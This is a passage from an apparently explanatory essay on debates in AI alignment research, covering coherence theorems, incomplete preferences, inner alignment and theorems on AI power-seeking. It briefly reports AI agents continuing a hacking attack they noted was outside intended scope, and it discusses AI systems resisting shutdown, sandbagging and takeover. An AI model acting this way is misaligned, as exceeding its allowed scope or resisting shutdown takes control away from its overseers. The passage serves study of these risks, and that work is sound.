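A related conflict arises because getting a system to do what people want differs in practice from getting it to avoid what they don't want, although the two are logically equivalent. Let D(a) mean that the system does act a, and W(a) mean that its developers want it to. Then "everything it does is wanted", ∀a (D(a) → W(a)), is equivalent to "it does nothing unwanted", ∀a (¬W(a) → ¬D(a)). But developers test whether a system does what they want on a fixed set of tasks, and they can't list every way it might go wrong. Training can therefore raise a model's mathematics scores while making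 it hallucinate more. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which had higher hallucination rates than GPT-4.5 on the PersonQA test.

### Objections to the three ideals

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that people who disagree about alignment merely have different values, or that one broad concept could cover all their concerns. Jha and colleagues reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give low priority to preventing one must think it implausible, which is a belief about facts. That doesn't follow, because a researcher could find a takeover plausible but think that nobody can usefully work on it yet.

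Their reply about a single broad concept is weaker. They argue that if a change helps with one ideal and hurts another, no single ideal can include both, just as nothing can be red all over and green all over. But a change can make a car faster and less safe, and people's single idea of a good car still includes both speed and safety. A machine that never invents facts and never tries to take over would satisfy both ideals. The conflict is over which changes to make first and what risks to accept on the way.

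A more modest objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues agree that some work serves all three. For example, filtering harmful material out of training data might reduce both social harms and takeover risk without making a model much less useful. But they answer that even an outside audit can go wrong if the auditor checks for demographic bias when the real worry is that a system could copy itself, or the other way round. They found no published argument that the ideals are broadly compatible.

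The last objection is that they have no data. They reply that researchers must identify the competing ideals before measuring a conflict between them, and that counting citations can reveal separate research communities but not whether their aims conflict. They suggest measuring how often changes that reduce hallucination also increase abilities useful for scheming, and whether models that know more about their situation are better at sandbagging. This order is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the conflict unknown.

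If both sides stop saying "aligned", they can agree that the improved chatbot is more accurate. They may still disagree about whether it is better at recognising tests, how likely a takeover is, and how much risk the immediate benefits are worth. Experiments could help answer the first question, but the last is partly a matter of values.

The three ideals explain less of the disagreement within theoretical alignment research than they might seem to. Dai, Christiano and Yudkowsky all worried mainly about very capable future systems, so most of their disagreements were among people who shared the ideal of takeover avoidance. The different meanings of "alignment" better explain why theorists, product teams and critics of AI's social effects misunderstand one another.

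### "Reward", "optimizer" and other suggestive names

The definition of takeover avoidance also depends on what it means for a system to "optimize for" something, which theorists dispute. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2024) argued that such words bring in assumptions that nobody has defended. He took the idea from an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected to programmers calling part of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott told them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

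Turner's list of suspect terms includes "agent", "utility", "power-seeking" and "optimization pressure". "Reward" is the clearest example. In reinforcement learning, a computer scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers call the score a reward. Because people usually want rewards, they can easily move from "training used this reward" to "the system wants this reward" without an argument. Turner thinks the reward shapes the system, but that the system probably won't pursue the reward.

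He went further and wrote that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" comes down to "subtle word games". He estimated in the comments that such games had wasted about 3,000 hours of his life.

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, agreed that the names were suggestive but denied that the better arguments for risk depended on them. He and Turner discussed a 2022 argument by Ajeya Cotra that ordinary training methods could lead a powerful AI to take over. Turner said that without the word "reward", Cotra would have less reason to expect a system to pursue some long-term goals rather than others. Greenblatt proposed replacing "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and said that the argument would be just as strong.

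They had in effect run the elimination test, and they still disagreed about what training would make a system pursue. Greenblatt had his own doubts about Cotra's conclusion, unrelated to wording. He thought developers might be able to prevent this kind of takeover by training a second copy of the model to flag bad actions, as long as people could recognise those actions as bad.

Another commenter suggested criticising arguments instead of vocabulary, since a critic who finds a bad step can show the mistake by translating the loaded word. The commenter used "expectation" to mean a weighted average and didn't want to prove each time that it had nothing to do with a machine's inner life. Turner answered that he usually objected only when he saw a mistake in reasoning. He had noticed the words people used, talked to them, and found errors that matched those words. That is better evidence than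 the words alone, though Turner was the only judge of what counted as an error.

In another reply, a commenter agreed that terms such as "optimizer", "goal" and "utility" confuse people, and had met many who confidently predicted disaster on the basis of word games. The commenter said these were mostly newcomers, such as fellows of the MATS training programme, and that senior researchers and people who had worked a lot with real models seemed much less confused. The commenter blamed recruitment, in which very junior people explain the arguments to even more junior people and lose the details. The commenter also partly blamed MIRI for explaining ideas such as the "sharp left turn" mainly through metaphor.

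If that is right, suggestive names make the field harder to enter but explain little about disagreements among people who have been in it for twenty years. But this is one person's impression, and Turner is an experienced researcher who says he was misled too. His revised essay, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, leaves out the sentence about word games and adds "reasoning" and "hallucination" to the list. Replacing "hallucination" with "false statement" would make no difference to Jha and colleagues' example.

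One commenter on Turner's original post wrote that people who call a process "optimization" often don't ask what feedback loop increases the quantity, when it operates and whether it always has the same effect. The commenter thought this habit was a large part of why early alignment research made so little progress, but gave no example of a result it had delayed.

### Two definitions of "inner alignment"

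"Optimizer" causes a more technical problem in the definition of inner alignment. *What is outer alignment?* draws the usual distinction between specifying the right objective for an AI (outer alignment) and making sure that the AI ends up trying to accomplish that objective and not some other one (inner alignment). Like Christiano's definition, this definition of inner alignment depends heavily on what "trying" means.

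Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced a stricter version in 2019, based on what happens inside the system. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is a search through possible settings of a network. If it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is a mesa-objective. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the objective used in training. A network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective, so it can't fail in this way.

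Other researchers define the problem by behaviour. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin.

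The agent had an inner alignment failure by the behavioural definition, since it skilfully pursued the wrong thing. To apply Hubinger's definition, someone would first have to look inside the network. If the agent had learned only habits such as "move right" and "jump over obstacles", it wasn't a mesa-optimizer, and its failure was of another kind. Two researchers can agree about everything the agent did and everything in its network and still disagree about whether it had an inner alignment failure, so that part of the dispute is about what the term means.

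Researchers can ask whether training will produce networks that search through plans, and whether such networks would be more dangerous, without using the terms "inner alignment" and "optimizer". An agent with a habit of running right may get stuck in a level that requires going left. An agent that searches for ways to reach the end may find a new route, but it might also keep pursuing the wrong goal in situations its designers never considered. Researchers who expect training to produce search have a reason to look for signs of it inside networks, while those who don't may learn more by testing behaviour in many new settings. A shared definition would make it clearer which question they were arguing about, but they would still need evidence about the networks.

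### Whether alignment has a definite target

In 2026 researchers were still disputing what "alignment" means. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that alignment isn't well defined, because it assumes people have a stable and identifiable set of intentions or values.

Part of Großmann's complaint is that people use "misaligned" in two ways. Some apply it to a system that departs from what its developers or users intended, and others to any system that causes harm. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its developers might have been delighted. If transformers later caused serious harm, someone who judges by consequences could call the original AI misaligned, although nobody could have foreseen the harm. Großmann recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance.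 Otherwise people can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended, which makes a claim of misalignment very hard to refute.

Separating the two uses ends that part of the dispute, and in some cases this is easy. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. One of the AI agents had noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but the agents carried on. METR could call this misalignment without deciding how much harm it did.

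His other objections survive the test. Someone has to choose whose intentions or values count, find out what those people want, and allow for the fact that they may change their minds, perhaps because of the AI. He considers a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles chosen by a fair process, so that people with different values needn't agree on one set. He finds it more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says it moves the difficulty to deciding what a fair process is. He also cites Jha and colleagues as showing that improving one kind of alignment can worsen another, but they established less than that.

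Christiano had acknowledged much of this in 2018, when he wrote that clarifying "what the person wants" was part of the alignment problem. Großmann argues from a similar difficulty that the problem has no definite target. Both consider "what people want" too vague, but Christiano expected a more precise concept to emerge as research progressed, while Großmann expects the target to keep changing.

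## The dispute over coherence theorems

Alignment researchers have also disagreed about what some old and precise theorems prove. For about fifteen years, papers and forum posts repeated the claim that, roughly, an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is at least as good in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one. People who made the claim usually added that it had been proved mathematically, in results they called coherence theorems.

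The claim was one step in an argument about AI risk. A very capable AI presumably won't throw away things it wants, so if the claim is true, such an AI will behave like an expected-utility maximizer. Many researchers then argued that a maximizer would probably pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody had proved that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He also argued that anyone could have found this out by looking up the theorems.

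### How the claim spread

The claim seems to start with Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would converge on one design, based on John von Neumann's work in economics, and would have drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived expected utility from a set of axioms. Omohundro instead offered to derive it from a lack of "vulnerabilities", or ways an agent can lose resources for nothing.

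The standard example of a vulnerability is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader gives it an apple for its banana, then a cherry for the apple, then a banana for the cherry. The agent has its banana back and is three cents poorer, and the trader can start again. An agent that ranked the fruits from best to worst would have refused at least one of the trades.

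Yudkowsky popularized the idea, writing of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all lead to expected utility. He compared them to spotlights pointed at one mathematical structure. He said his own examples were only demonstrations, and named Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as actual coherence theorems. Thornley collected fourteen papers, posts and other pieces that he thought made the claim, including some by people who disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else in the argument.

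### Shah and Grace on whether a maximizer has goals

In 2018 Rohin Shah objected to the step from maximizing expected utility to having goals. He pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot might lie on the floor and twitch. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action the robot in fact takes after h, and 0 otherwise. The robot scores 1, the highest possible value, at every moment, so it maximizes this utility function. But it isn't pursuing anything in the ordinary sense, and it poses no threat. Shah thought that people would probably build AI systems with goals, but that the theorems gave no reason to expect this.

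In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted the argument as technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) replied more fully in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agreed that coherence doesn't entirely rule out any behaviour, but said it could make some behaviour much more likely. And an observer who can invent a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour hasn't shown that the agent's own preferences are consistent.

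Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for about what $5 would have bought. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently, it is wasting money by its own standards, and the program or its makers have a reason to fix that.

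Grace guessed that agents corrected in this way would usually keep similar preferences and pursue them with less waste, so they would look more goal-directed. She didn't know how strong this pressure was. She noted that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles.

Shah and Grace were arguing about what follows if an agent maximizes expected utility. Both had taken for granted the earlier step, that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Shah wrote that an agent that departs from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy". Grace wrote something similar, but added that the situations in which the agent would lose might never arise.

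### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery too. X ≽ Y means that an agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X doesn't. It is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y, if both hold. The theorem uses four axioms.

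| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent likes one of them at least as much as the other | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for all 0 < p < 1 |
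| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some mixture is worse | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z, for some p and q between 0 and 1 |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U for which X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). So an agent that breaks any axiom isn't an expected-utility maximizer in this sense. But the theorem contains nothing about trades, losses or dominated strategies. Using it to predict how an AI will behave requires a reason to think the AI will satisfy the axioms.

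Thornley went through the other results that people had cited and found that none of them filled the gap.

| Result | What it shows | Why it doesn't establish the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility, with probabilities worked out from the preferences themselves | It has nothing to do with dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another set of axioms leads to expected utility | It has nothing to do with dominated strategies either |
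| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can sell an agent bets that are certain to lose overall if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or if it revises them in a non-standard way | They restrict beliefs and leave preferences alone |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

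The complete class theorem comes closest to being a coherence theorem, since it connects dominated strategies with expected utility. But it applies only to agents that already satisfy two of the four axioms. Omohundro's derivation had a similar gap because he overlooked completeness. He treated an argument against circular preferences as if it showed that the agent ranks all its options.

### Two ways to have no preference

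Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argued that an agent can also have a preferential gap, meaning that it lacks a preference without being indifferent. Adding a small bonus to X distinguishes the two cases. An agent that was indifferent between X and Y will now prefer X, while an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. Thornley was replying to the view that completeness is obvious because an agent offered X or Y has to take one of them, and must be indifferent if it prefers neither.

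Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots, each containing ten dollars. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, the agent now prefers that pot, which shows that it was indifferent before. Now suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would now prefer the egg with the dollar, so this agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

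No utility function can represent a gap. If the egg and the album had equal utilities, the agent would prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. If their utilities were unequal, the agent would prefer one of them to the other. The original claim therefore implies that any agent with a gap is liable to choose dominated strategies.

### The money pump against incomplete preferences

In 1997, Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book about money-pump arguments. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent strictly prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B. It knows in advance which choices it will face.

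1. At node 1 the agent can take A, which ends the sequence, or go on to node 2. Going on may get it B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may go on.
2. At node 2 it can take B or A-minus. It doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so it may take A-minus.

The agent now has only the egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar, so its strategy is dominated. An agent with complete preferences would have avoided this. For example, if it assigned a utility of 11 to both A and B and 10 to A-minus, it would have taken B at node 2.

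But the agent's preferences also allowed it to take B at node 2 instead of A-minus. Thornley therefore proposed a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. The agent turned down A when it went on at node 1. A-minus is worse than A, so the policy rules it out and the agent takes B. The agent has no preference between B and A, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

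A policy like this might avoid the loss here only by making the agent act against its preferences somewhere else. Thornley proves that this doesn't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can work out what it would choose later and take that into account now. For example, if the agent can either take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z, it can work out which of Y and Z it would choose before deciding whether to take X.

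1. The agent can see what is coming, so it goes on only if at least one of Y and Z isn't worse than X.
2. Suppose Y is worse than X. The policy rules out Y, and the agent has to take Z.
3. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y.
4. In that case Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity. Y and Z would both be worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning covers longer sequences. The assumption that the agent knows its future options matters, but it doesn't favour agents with complete preferences. An agent may turn down A because it expects a choice between A-minus and something better than A, then discover that the alternative is worse than A-minus. It ends up with A-minus even if its preferences are complete, because it was wrong about its options.

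A commenter pointed out that Thornley's policy, as first stated, failed when outcomes depended on chance. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed $50 for a 90% chance of $100 and wins nothing. If someone then offers it $49, the policy would require it to refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley agreed that this was wrong and limited the policy to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new since its earlier choice.

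### What counts as a theorem

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the post's title was false. By the same reasoning, he wrote, someone could announce that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. It doesn't apply to some voting methods, because they don't use rankings or they leave part of the result to chance. These exceptions don't mean that Arrow failed to prove a theorem, or that everyone who mentions voting impossibility theorems is making an error. Habryka would have welcomed a post that argued only against completeness.

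Another commenter thought the comparison supported Thornley's position, because if someone argued from Arrow's theorem that all elections must go badly wrong, it would be reasonable to ask whether the theorem's conditions apply to the voting method being used.

Shah objected that every theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y", so a result that has assumptions can still be a theorem. To show that a coherence theorem was possible, he wrote one. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any state of the world to any other, and no series of moves back to its starting point ever costs the agent money overall. If the agent would pay to move from w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₃, then it must demand payment to move from w₃ back to w₁. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it only rules out cyclic preferences. Shah had already pointed out that it assumes completeness, because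 the function gives a price for every pair of states.

Much of this dispute was verbal. Thornley used "coherence theorem" for a result showing that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. His critics used it for any theorem about consistent preferences or beliefs. Once they set the phrase aside, Thornley and Shah could agree on a corrected version of the claim, that an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to choose dominated strategies if it doesn't maximize expected utility. Shah concluded that they agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake.

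The remaining question is partly about substance. Shah argued that an English summary of a theorem can't list every assumption, and that a good author mentions the ones readers might reject. By that standard, leaving out completeness was acceptable only if that assumption isn't in serious doubt.

One exchange cleared up a separate misunderstanding. Habryka pointed out that a very powerful AI could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one trivial situation that never comes up, and said that hardly anyone Thornley had quoted would deny this. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim than Habryka supposed, namely that every agent without a utility function would choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. An agent that follows Thornley's policy is a counterexample to that claim even if every possible situation comes up.

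### Whether trained systems will have complete preferences

Applying any of these theorems to an AI requires a bridge assumption, a claim that the objects in the theorem correspond to real systems. Thornley later put the question as whether sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the four axioms.

Gustafsson defended the money pump in reply to Thornley. He argued that a rational agent at node 2 should consider only the options still open to it. It can no longer have A, so A gives it no reason to refuse A-minus. Thornley was willing to grant this for the sake of argument, but he was predicting what capable machines will do, and a machine might remember what it turned down whether or not it has a reason to. Gustafsson's argument would apply to AI only if advanced systems ignore their past choices, and neither training nor engineering obviously makes them do so.

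Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined the argument that an AI must act like an expected-utility maximizer to avoid exploitation. He concluded that the argument fails, but that seeing how it fails helps in working out how to model advanced AI.

Habryka asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. A commenter suggested a system that would need too many resources to compare everything with everything else, one that copies human values along with their gaps, and one that developers have trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Another commenter thought a machine that could reflect on its preferences would work out whether the egg or the album was worth more, at least when the stakes were high. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody in the discussion had tested either on a trained system.

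Another question is whether an agent that follows the policy has complete preferences in practice. Once it has chosen A over B, it must act as if it preferred A to anything worse than B. A commenter argued that after enough choices the agent would look like a maximizer from the outside. Thornley agreed that this could happen, but said it might take a very long time or never happen. The agent could continue to have no preference between A and a slightly improved B. An observer could in principle detect this by offering small bonuses, as with the egg and the album.

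The most developed reply came from John Wentworth and David Lorell in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023). Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* depicts him complaining that alignment researchers don't understand "the most basic theory of agents", and his essay "Why Subagents?" modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Such an agent trades only when it gets something it strictly prefers. This protects it from the money pump above, but as Thornley noted, it can still miss out on better options. For example, an agent that has A might be able to swap it for B, and then swap B for something better than A. If it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, it refuses the first swap and never reaches the second.

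Wentworth and Lorell argued that the members of such a committee can gain by making deals, and that these deals fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent will face one of two offers tomorrow, each with a probability of one half. One would give the first member 10 units of utility and take 1 from the second. The other would do the reverse. If both members keep their vetoes, the agent refuses either offer and neither member gains anything. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units. A committee that makes enough deals of this kind ends up trading one member's interests against the other's at a fixed rate, and so has a single utility function.

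Sami Petersen, who worked out a more formal version of Thornley's policy, doubted this. Under his version, no other sequence of choices is better by the agent's own standards, given what it knows, and his results hold for decision problems of any size. He asked for a case in which the agent itself, not just its imagined committee members, strictly prefers to make such a deal. In the example with the two offers, accepting is better for both members in advance, so it might seem to be such a case. But an agent that plans ahead could accept the offers for that reason and keep its gaps everywhere else. How far it would move towards complete preferences depends on how many such opportunities it meets, which in turn depends on its environment and training.

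Yudkowsky returned to Shah's old objection in a comment written after the hacking incident involving Hugging Face. He argued that rewarding later outcomes in training penalizes strategies that return to where they started, so it will tend to produce systems with consistent rankings. This is a better argument than appealing to theorems alone, because it rests on a process that acts on real machines. It works well against circular preferences but does less to show that training will fill gaps in an agent's preferences, since an agent that remembers which options it has turned down can avoid waste despite the gaps.

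One researcher replied that the argument also requires the AI to care mainly about outcomes. He imagined a class of teenagers in a play stock market who want share prices to hit numbers they find funny and don't care how much fake money they end up with. They would pass up many easy profits. Someone else answered that these students would soon run out of money, and that consistent traders would then set the prices. The commenters also argued about whether "coherence arguments" includes arguments about training or only arguments about preferences, which restarted the old verbal dispute alongside a real one about what training produces.

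The answer matters to a proposal for keeping AI systems under control. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley suggested training agents to have incomplete preferences. An agent with complete preferences has a reason to resist shutdown if it even slightly prefers a longer run to a shorter one, and a reason to cause shutdown if it prefers the shorter run. Exact indifference would avoid both problems, but the smallest improvement to either run would create a preference. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that survives such small improvements. The proposal could not work if capable agents always ended up with complete preferences.

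### Why the error lasted

Anyone could have checked the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern listed completeness among their axioms in the 1940s. Robert Aumann, whose theorem about disagreement came up earlier, had questioned that axiom in 1962, and economists had since studied incomplete preferences as a way to describe indecisive people and groups whose members want different things.

Most of the correction was already available to some alignment researchers, but nobody had revised the standard statement of the claim. *AI prediction case study 5*, an earlier critique of Omohundro, identified the move to a utility function as a key assumption and traced it to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Wentworth had described agents that have gaps in their preferences but avoid being exploited. When someone in the 2023 discussion linked to two old comments on the subject, another participant found they had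 strongly upvoted both at the time. Shah thought his 2018 post had made the same point in plain English by arguing that coherence doesn't require an agent to have preferences at all.

Loose vocabulary helped an unproved claim survive. "Coherence theorems" could mean a list of real results or the stronger claim that nobody had proved, so a challenge to the claim could look like a denial of the results. One reference page defined the phrase as covering theorems in which an agent must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens", which is too general to check. Yudkowsky also tended to attribute doubts about utility to a lack of practice. He wrote that people might need to work through dozens of exercises before they understood the idea as he did, which didn't encourage them to look for a missing axiom.

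The history of the error suggests that the field lacked expert readers more than it lacked formal notation. A full list of assumptions would have included completeness, and a reader could then have asked whether it applied to AI. But Omohundro did present a derivation, and the gap was in the derivation. Even in Shah's short theorem, completeness is hidden in the definition of a function. The correction came when people trained in philosophy examined the argument. Thornley wrote his post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, and when he asked Bales for comments, Bales already had a draft on the same subject. A referee who knew decision theory might have noticed the problem in 2007, though this is a guess. The forum dealt with the correction quickly, and its readers improved Thornley's policy.

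The delay's effect on the field is harder to judge. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggests that the focus on agents with a single consistent goal "set the field back a bit", and that much of the work on such agents won't apply to real systems. The error about theorems may not account for all of this, since researchers could have had other reasons to study ideal maximizers. Shah and Habryka both thought the better arguments for AI risk never depended on that error. The most plausible loss is narrower, namely research on agents with incomplete preferences. Anyone who believed that capable agents must have complete preferences had no reason to try building useful agents without them, and Thornley's shutdown proposal came out only a year after he had argued that complete preferences weren't necessary.

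## The theorems about power-seeking and what they were taken to prove

A later step in the argument about AI risk is the claim that a very capable AI will seek power whatever its final goal is. Researchers defended this claim in prose for about ten years before a few of them proved a theorem about it.

In early papers, Omohundro attributed "drives" towards survival and resources to self-improving machines. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into what is now called the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain means, such as acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Crawford (2023) jokes that anyone who wants an apple pie must first become dictator of the universe. In the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Alex Turner describes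 machines with three different goals: paperclips, a blue webcam pixel, and people who look happy. Each machine would do better if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off.

### Two senses of "drive"

In 2019 some of the best-known researchers in AI argued about the thesis on Facebook. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an article arguing that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Stuart Russell replied with a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for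 power.

LeCun said he understood this perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He added that people could build cars without brakes, but they don't. Zador compared the murderous robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a valid but unlikely solution. Russell answered that companies put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time, such as when Facebook maximized clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

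LeCun and Zador mostly used "drive" to mean an urge that evolution or an engineer has built in, while Russell used it to mean a step in the best plan for doing something else. They also meant different things by a machine's goal or objective. Russell's robot had one fixed objective, while LeCun expected an objective with safeguards that the machine's handlers could keep revising.

With those words banned, most of the argument about instincts disappears. Both sides could accept that, in Russell's model, a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee would disable the person. They still disagreed about whether people would build very powerful machines with badly designed objectives and fail to correct them in time. LeCun eventually described the disagreement in almost the same way, suggesting that everyone accepted the need for objectives that people can update but differed over the risk of accidentally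 building a dangerous system whose objective nobody could modify. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell wouldn't.

In his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He wrote that the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best thing for an agent to do, given an environment and some beliefs about what the agent's objective might be.

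### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made that question precise. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence theorems don't show that an AI will have goals, co-wrote it.

The theorems use the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model of choices made one step at a time. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. In Pac-Man, the state is whatever is on the screen. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a policy picks an action in every state. An optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward, with later rewards discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now.

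Let V*(s, γ) be the total that an optimal policy collects from state s. Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average this total over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

They subtract R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the sum over all future steps into a weighted average, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

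Suppose an agent can go left to state A, where it stays forever, or right to a junction. From the junction it can go to B, C or D, where it also stays forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent values future rewards almost as much as immediate ones (γ is close to 1), so its best choice depends almost entirely on the reward in the state where it ends up.

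1. Each of the four end states has the same chance of having the highest reward. A has it for one quarter of reward functions, so going left is optimal for one quarter and going right for three quarters.
2. An agent at A has no choice left, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent at the junction can take the best of three rewards. The best of n such random numbers averages n/(n + 1), so its power is 3/4. (That this matches the three quarters in the first step is a coincidence.)
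3. If the agent cared only about the next step (γ close to 0), it would compare the reward at A with the reward at the junction, and each direction would be optimal half the time.

Early versions of the theorems assumed, as this example does, that rewards are independent and identically distributed. The published version replaces that assumption with an argument from symmetry. Take any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to A, B, C and D, and A gets the 9 in only 6 of them. More generally, whenever A has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of A and B produces a case in which going right is better. Each case that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so the cases favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function. Their general result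 requires the options on one side to contain a relabelled copy of the options on the other, and "most" means that the side with more options gets at least as many votes.

Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, like state A. In Pac-Man, a player who touches a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. A player who cares about long-run average reward will therefore avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the game's score.

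The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power is not a tautology, because "power" does not just mean whatever an optimal agent goes after. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because for them the more powerful state is a detour.

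### From the theorem to a real machine

Using the theorem to predict what an AI will do requires at least three further assumptions, and the paper itself raises doubts about all of them.

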